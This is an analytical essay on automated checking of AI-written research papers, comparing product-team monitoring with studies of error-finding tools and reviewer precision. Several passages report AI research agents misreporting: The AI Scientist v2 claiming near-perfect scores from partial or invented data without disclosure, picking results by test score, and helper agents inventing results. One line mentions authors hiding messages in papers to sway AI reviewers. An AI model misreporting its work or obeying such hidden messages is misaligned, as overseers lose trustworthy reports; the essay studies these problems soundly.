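The evidence that a lack of labels keeps teams from testing particular behaviours in detail is thin, because it comes mainly from one person. Eight of Cabrera and colleagues' 18 participants did no such testing, and all eight wanted to do more. The paper quotes only one of them on the reason, and that person blamed the lack of an easy system to set up, not a lack of labels.

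The 8% figure is probably low partly because labelling costs and the choice of thresholds came under other themes. A team that can't choose a threshold because nobody knows what a good answer looks like would fall outside the 8%. When Cannavale and colleagues asked practitioners directly, 77% agreed that clear test oracles were lacking. Agreeing with a statement is easier than thinking of a problem unprompted, so the true importance of missing answers probably lies between these two figures. A better test would be to ask teams that have no monitoring what checks they considered and why they decided against them.

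Some teams find a substitute for correct answers but don't know what to do with the results. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, and 17 had this problem. The team that had settled on groundedness never agreed on what to do about a score of 0.5. When the interviewee from that team asked whether the company would withdraw the product over a bad score, nobody answered.

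## What these reasons predict for checking AI-produced research

Some AI systems can now plan a study, run the experiments and write the paper with little human help. If they produce papers faster than people can read them, journals and laboratories will have to rely on automatic checks. Product teams drop such checks because of false alarms, upkeep and missing ground truth. Each reason leads to a prediction that evidence from research can support or contradict:

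- False alarms: most flags on papers will be wrong, so people will spend most of their checking time on sound work.
- Maintenance: people will keep up checks that serve many papers, but hardly anyone will write one for a single experiment.
- Ground truth: checkers will be better at finding contradictions between a paper, its code and its logs than at judging whether a new result is right.

All three predictions are inferred from evidence about product teams. The measurements used to test them come from research, but mostly from papers written by people rather than AI.

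### A thousand papers a day

Imagine a laboratory that receives 1,000 AI-written papers a day, 700 of them sound, and runs 20 independent checks on each. If each check gives a false alarm on 2% of sound papers, the share of sound papers with at least one flag is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

That is about 230 papers a day. At 20 minutes each, people would spend about 77 hours a day checking papers that had nothing wrong with them, which is full-time work for nearly ten reviewers.

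With the same error rates, a check is much more precise when the fault it looks for is common. If 30% of 1,000 papers have the fault and the check catches 90% of them, it raises 270 correct flags and 14 false ones, a precision of about 95%. The fraud team's check had the same error rates, but its precision was only 18% because faults were rare.

The laboratory couldn't expect 95% precision from all 20 checks, though. If the 300 faulty papers had one fault each, spread evenly over 20 kinds, each check would have only 15 faulty papers to find. Together the checks would raise 270 correct flags and about 394 false ones, and precision would drop to 41%. So whether most flags are wrong depends on how common each kind of fault is and on what counts as a fault.

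### Automated error finders on real papers

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, found that language models had very low precision when checking papers for errors. They built SPOT, a set of 83 recent papers from ten fields, containing 91 errors that the papers' own authors had admitted and that were serious enough for a published correction or a retraction. They asked ten language models to list every error in each paper. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the known errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched one.

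These figures imply about 315 flags, or nearly four per paper. SPOT counts every flag that doesn't match a listed error as false, so even a model that found all 91 errors would have had a precision of only 29% with that many flags. Son and colleagues examined some of the models' answers with specialists and concluded that the models were very unlikely to have found real errors that weren't on the list.

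Other evidence suggests that published papers contain many unlisted mistakes. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from two copies of GPT-5. One flags objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text, and the other removes flags it classifies as false. People confirmed 263 of the checker's 316 flags in 60 machine learning papers, a precision of 83.2%. If each paper had only one publicly admitted error, SPOT's scoring would have given the same flags a precision of at most 19%.

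The 83.2% precision is probably favourable to the tool. Bianchi and colleagues judged their own tool's flags, and they sampled only papers in which it had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake, meaning one that could change the results or mislead a reader. They also counted small mistakes. People rated 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive, and counting only those lowers precision to 27%.

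Minor mistakes add to the workload. Across 2,500 papers from two major machine learning conferences and a journal, the checker flagged 99.2% of papers, with an average of 4.7 flags each. At that rate, the laboratory's 1,000 papers would produce about 4,700 flags a day. If each flag took 20 minutes to check and 83% were correct, people would spend about 260 hours a day on false flags and 1,290 on real mistakes, many of them minor. The fraud team had the same problem with the correct but useless warning about screen sizes.

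The laboratory could read only the flags that the checker labels as substantive. The checker gave that label to 62 of the 86 confirmed mistakes that people considered substantive. The laboratory would save a lot of reading but miss more than a quarter of the substantive mistakes the checker had found.

Systems from 2026 probably find more errors, but the improvement is smaller than one published comparison suggests. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Google's tool found 89.7% of 29 errors in equations and proofs, in 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half by itself. The paper compares these results with the original 21.1%, but that figure covers every kind of error, including duplicated images, of which o3 found none. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had found 62.6% within four attempts.

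Researchers can also plant errors in papers and count how many a checker finds. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test of twelve systems on 357 errors planted in 30 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review). Given the same instructions, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on copies without planted errors. If the laboratory's whole set of checks wrongly flagged 10% of sound papers, the laboratory would have 70 papers to look at each day instead of 230.

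However, planted errors are a poor way to measure precision. A flag on an untouched passage may be a false alarm or may point to a mistake that was already there, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) explains that only an expert can tell which. A language model wrote that benchmark's errors, so language models may notice them easily. In a manual audit, 82.5% of the sampled errors were valid, so a reviewer could lose marks for correctly ignoring the invalid ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), based on 100 errors planted in ten papers, also does not measure precision and warns that planted errors may not resemble natural ones.

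One bad check can greatly lower the precision of a whole set. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a tool that raised 1,755 flags on 27 preprints, about 65 per paper. A language model classified 379 of the most prominent flags as 14% correct, 60% false and 26% uncertain. About three-quarters of all flags came from a single check, which looks up whether each cited work exists. Many references had no permanent identifier, so the tool had to search by title and often failed. Simple text checks, such as whether every citation points to an entry in the reference list, produced almost no false alarms.

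| Study | What counted as a correct flag | Precision | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, best model | A match with an error the paper's authors had admitted | 6.1% | 21.1% of 91 real errors |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Any objective mistake that a person confirmed | 83.2% | 60.0% of 90 planted errors |
| *sciwrite-lint* | A flag that a language model judged correct | 14%, with 26% uncertain | 98.5% of 68 planted citation and cross-reference errors |

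The results for serious errors fit the prediction that most flags will be wrong, but those for mistakes of any size do not. For small mistakes, the laboratory would have too many correct flags to read.

### One check for one paper, or one for thousands

The fraud team reuses each check in hundreds of nightly runs, but a check written for one experiment may run only once. Suppose a check takes eight hours to write, 30% of papers have the fault it looks for, and it catches 90% of those faults. Run on a single paper, it catches 0.27 faults on average, which works out to about 30 hours of writing per fault caught. If the same check works on 1,000 papers, the writing time falls to less than two minutes per fault caught.

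Having a language model write checks can save about as much time as sharing them. If a person needs only half an hour to read the model's check, the time spent per fault for a single paper falls to under two hours. These figures are invented and leave out the time people spend on flags.

The evidence from research is indirect. It shows that people build shared checks, but not how many hours they spend maintaining them. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes four checks for papers written by different AI systems. One looks for code that breaks the rules of the task, such as by containing the answers to known test cases. Another confirms that the cited works exist, and another compares the paper's description of its method with the code. A small program called an adapter first puts each system's paper, code and references into a common format, so the checks can stay the same.

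The adapter probably needs much of the upkeep, since someone has to write one for each new system and repair it when a system changes its files. Shared checks are also run on material their developers didn't plan for. The full set of checks in *sciwrite-lint* failed to finish on three of 30 papers, and the tool's reference search worked badly on PDF files. But one repair to that search would help with every later paper, so it is easier to justify than repairing a check written for one experiment.

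There are also signs that AI systems can create checks specific to a single paper. SKEPTHICAL, a reviewing system introduced in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tests numerical claims by running code and mathematical claims with computer algebra. In effect, each claim gets its own check, which nobody has to maintain afterwards. Research agents can do something similar for their own work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents had several days to produce a paper and also supplied code that reproduced its results.

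Maintaining checks may be harder for AI systems than writing them. After some disappointing trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the agents' tools and instructions. It gave too much weight to a single run and changed rules throughout, without seeming to fix the main problems. This was one attempt, and it concerned research agents, not checks. But maintaining a check requires similar judgement about whether a single odd result justifies a new rule.

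The running cost may also be modest compared with the cost of the research. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent a $3,000 budget for using the model, of which it spent less than half, and a $60 credit for one review by a commercial AI tool. Reviewing 1,000 papers a day this way would cost $60,000 a day, which is a lot for a journal but probably not for whoever paid to produce the papers.

The maintenance prediction therefore looks partly right. People do build shared checks, but if AI systems can write a check for each claim, a check can be worth having even if it isn't run hundreds of times.

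### Checking a paper against its own records

Most fraud labels eventually arrive, though late, but a new research result may have no reference answer, since the purpose of the study was to find it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, avoided this problem by inventing a task whose answers they controlled. A hidden rule decides whether to accept a row of coloured shapes, and an AI system has to develop a method that learns the rule from examples.

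Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems that produce whole papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In one experiment, they gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so an honest method could score only about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It hadn't looked at the test answers, but in the suspicious runs it had often used only part of the data or made up its own, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this. Luo and colleagues knew the scores were too high because they had set the limit themselves, but an ordinary reviewer would have had no such limit to compare them with.

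Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which result to develop or report. They gave them five candidate studies, ranked by how well each method did in training and validation (the trial data used during development). The AI Scientist v2 never chose the lowest-ranked candidate when the test scores followed the same order, but chose it 49% of the time when the researchers reversed the scores. Agent Laboratory's figure rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing by test score makes a method look better than it is, because some candidates will do well by luck. A reader who sees only the winning result can't tell how many others the system tried.

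This kind of fault should be easier to find in the system's logs, which record each step, including discarded runs. Luo and colleagues tested this by having a language model check for four faults. For each fault, they used 200 cases, half with the fault, and gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

| Fault | Caught from the paper alone | Caught with logs and code | False alarms from the paper alone | False alarms with logs and code |
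|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly chosen test datasets | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best test result | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the checker did little better than chance, flagging 47% of faulty projects and 44% of sound ones. Adding logs and code improved its results considerably, but it still flagged 30% of sound projects, far above the 2% false-alarm rate in the laboratory example. Suppose 300 of the laboratory's 1,000 papers had one of these faults and the laboratory checked only for them. From the papers alone, the checker would catch 141 faulty papers and wrongly flag 310 sound ones. With logs and code, it would catch 235 and wrongly flag 210, so about 53% of the flagged papers would be faulty.

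These results are uncertain for two reasons. The systems never trained on test data on their own, so Luo and colleagues put that fault into existing projects by hand, and they added cases of misleading measures the same way. Planted faults may be easier to find. The checker was also a fairly small model from 2025, and a newer one might raise fewer false alarms. But even a much better model can't find a discarded run in a paper that doesn't mention it.

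Access to code also seems to help in reviewing papers written by people. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for reading the code and finding places where it didn't match the paper, and some said this was the only thing the AI reviewers did better than the human ones.

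### When the records agree but the result may be wrong

A paper can match its records and still be wrong. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit that compared the function names, settings and reported scores in an AI-written report with the system's files. The audit found no substantive mismatch, but the paper notes that this comparison doesn't replace an audit of the claims themselves. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) points out that a check may also recalculate a table from numbers the authors supplied, without rerunning the experiment. If the experiment went wrong, the recalculated table will be wrong too.

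Some scientific code does have reference answers. The studies in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) used numerical tests written by scientists, so the researchers knew which programs gave the expected results. But when they read 20 flags on programs that had passed, they couldn't establish which flags pointed to defects. In some cases the code differed from its written description. In others, the instructions contradicted themselves or the tests were too weak to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones.

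For a whole paper, the best substitute for ground truth may be the judgment of someone who has already worked on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days to write a paper. The original authors then graded the agent's papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6.

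The graders gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the graders found a few minor results interesting. But the agents had relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support. One had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which the grader called "a huge leap". The numbers could all have passed a consistency check despite this problem.

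AI reviewers did notice many of the same weaknesses. In 15 rounds of revision, the agents' built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Kirgis and colleagues therefore say that they can't establish how accurate the AI reviews were. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, so the verdict could depend on which tool a laboratory chooses. To find out whether AI reviewers can recognise quality, researchers would need to include some good papers.

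Expert grading is also slow and imperfect. If an expert needs two days per paper, grading a single day's output of 1,000 papers would take 2,000 working days. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. In ordinary peer review, reviewers may instead know too little about the question. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

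Human researchers also struggle to get correct answers to evaluate against. For *Perspective of Software Engineering Researchers on Machine Learning Practices*, Mojica-Hanke, Palacio and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers who apply machine learning to software engineering, and analysed 110 conference articles from 2011 to 2022. Eight of the 14 named evaluation and getting a correct ground truth as a challenge.

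Sanity checks, quick tests of whether data or results make sense, came up in at most five of the 14 interviews and in none of the articles. Nine interviewees talked about having people evaluate a model's output, but only 4% of the articles described it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that researchers may do things they don't write down, so the articles can't show that nobody ran a sanity check. Complete logs of AI-produced research could show whether one was run, so a reviewer may be able to check this more easily for an AI system's paper than for a person's.

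The measured results fit the ground-truth prediction fairly well. Checkers do better when they can compare a paper with its records, while the judgement that mattered most to Kirgis and colleagues required experts who already knew the question.

### Where the comparison with product teams fails

Research has no live users, so it can't rely on small trials and customer complaints as the fraud team can. Eleven of the 14 researchers told Mojica-Hanke and colleagues that they don't monitor models in use, and none of the 110 articles covered monitoring. The closest equivalent to a customer complaint may be a comment on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. Some of the errors in SPOT came from PubPeer. Such comments may come years after publication or never, so a fault can go unnoticed much longer than it would in a product. This makes checking before publication more valuable,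 although a wrong paper does little harm if nobody uses it.

The person who reads the flag may also know less about the paper than its author. An engineer on the fraud team who gets a warning about account age knows where the column comes from, but a reviewer who sees an odd number in a table may need an hour to find out what its author could explain in a minute. The figure of 20 minutes per paper may therefore be too low. As one remedy, *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* suggests that authors declare what their code is supposed to reproduce before anyone checks it.

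Authors also benefit when their papers pass. Luo and colleagues cite a report that researchers hid messages in papers to influence AI reviewers. A supplier of payment data gains nothing by fooling a schema check, so automatic checks may look more reliable in product teams' experience than they would be at a journal. If journals required logs, as Luo and colleagues recommend, some authors might edit those too.

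Alert fatigue affects people but not software, so a model can filter flags before anyone sees them, as the second model does in the checker by Bianchi and colleagues. In the example with 20 kinds of fault, a filter that removed 80% of the false flags and 10% of the correct ones would leave 243 correct flags and 79 false ones, raising precision from 41% to 75%. The filter would help less if it made the same mistakes as the first model.

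But agents that never tire of reading flags can still fail to act on them, with much the same result as an engineer who has stopped reading alerts. The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues received repeated critical reviews and responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews listed the most serious faults among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They also trusted the most lenient reviewer too much.

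The main agents did better when a flag had a definite answer. Each delegated some work to helper agents and had instructions to double-check what came back. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported a result, and the main agent had caught all five before the final draft.
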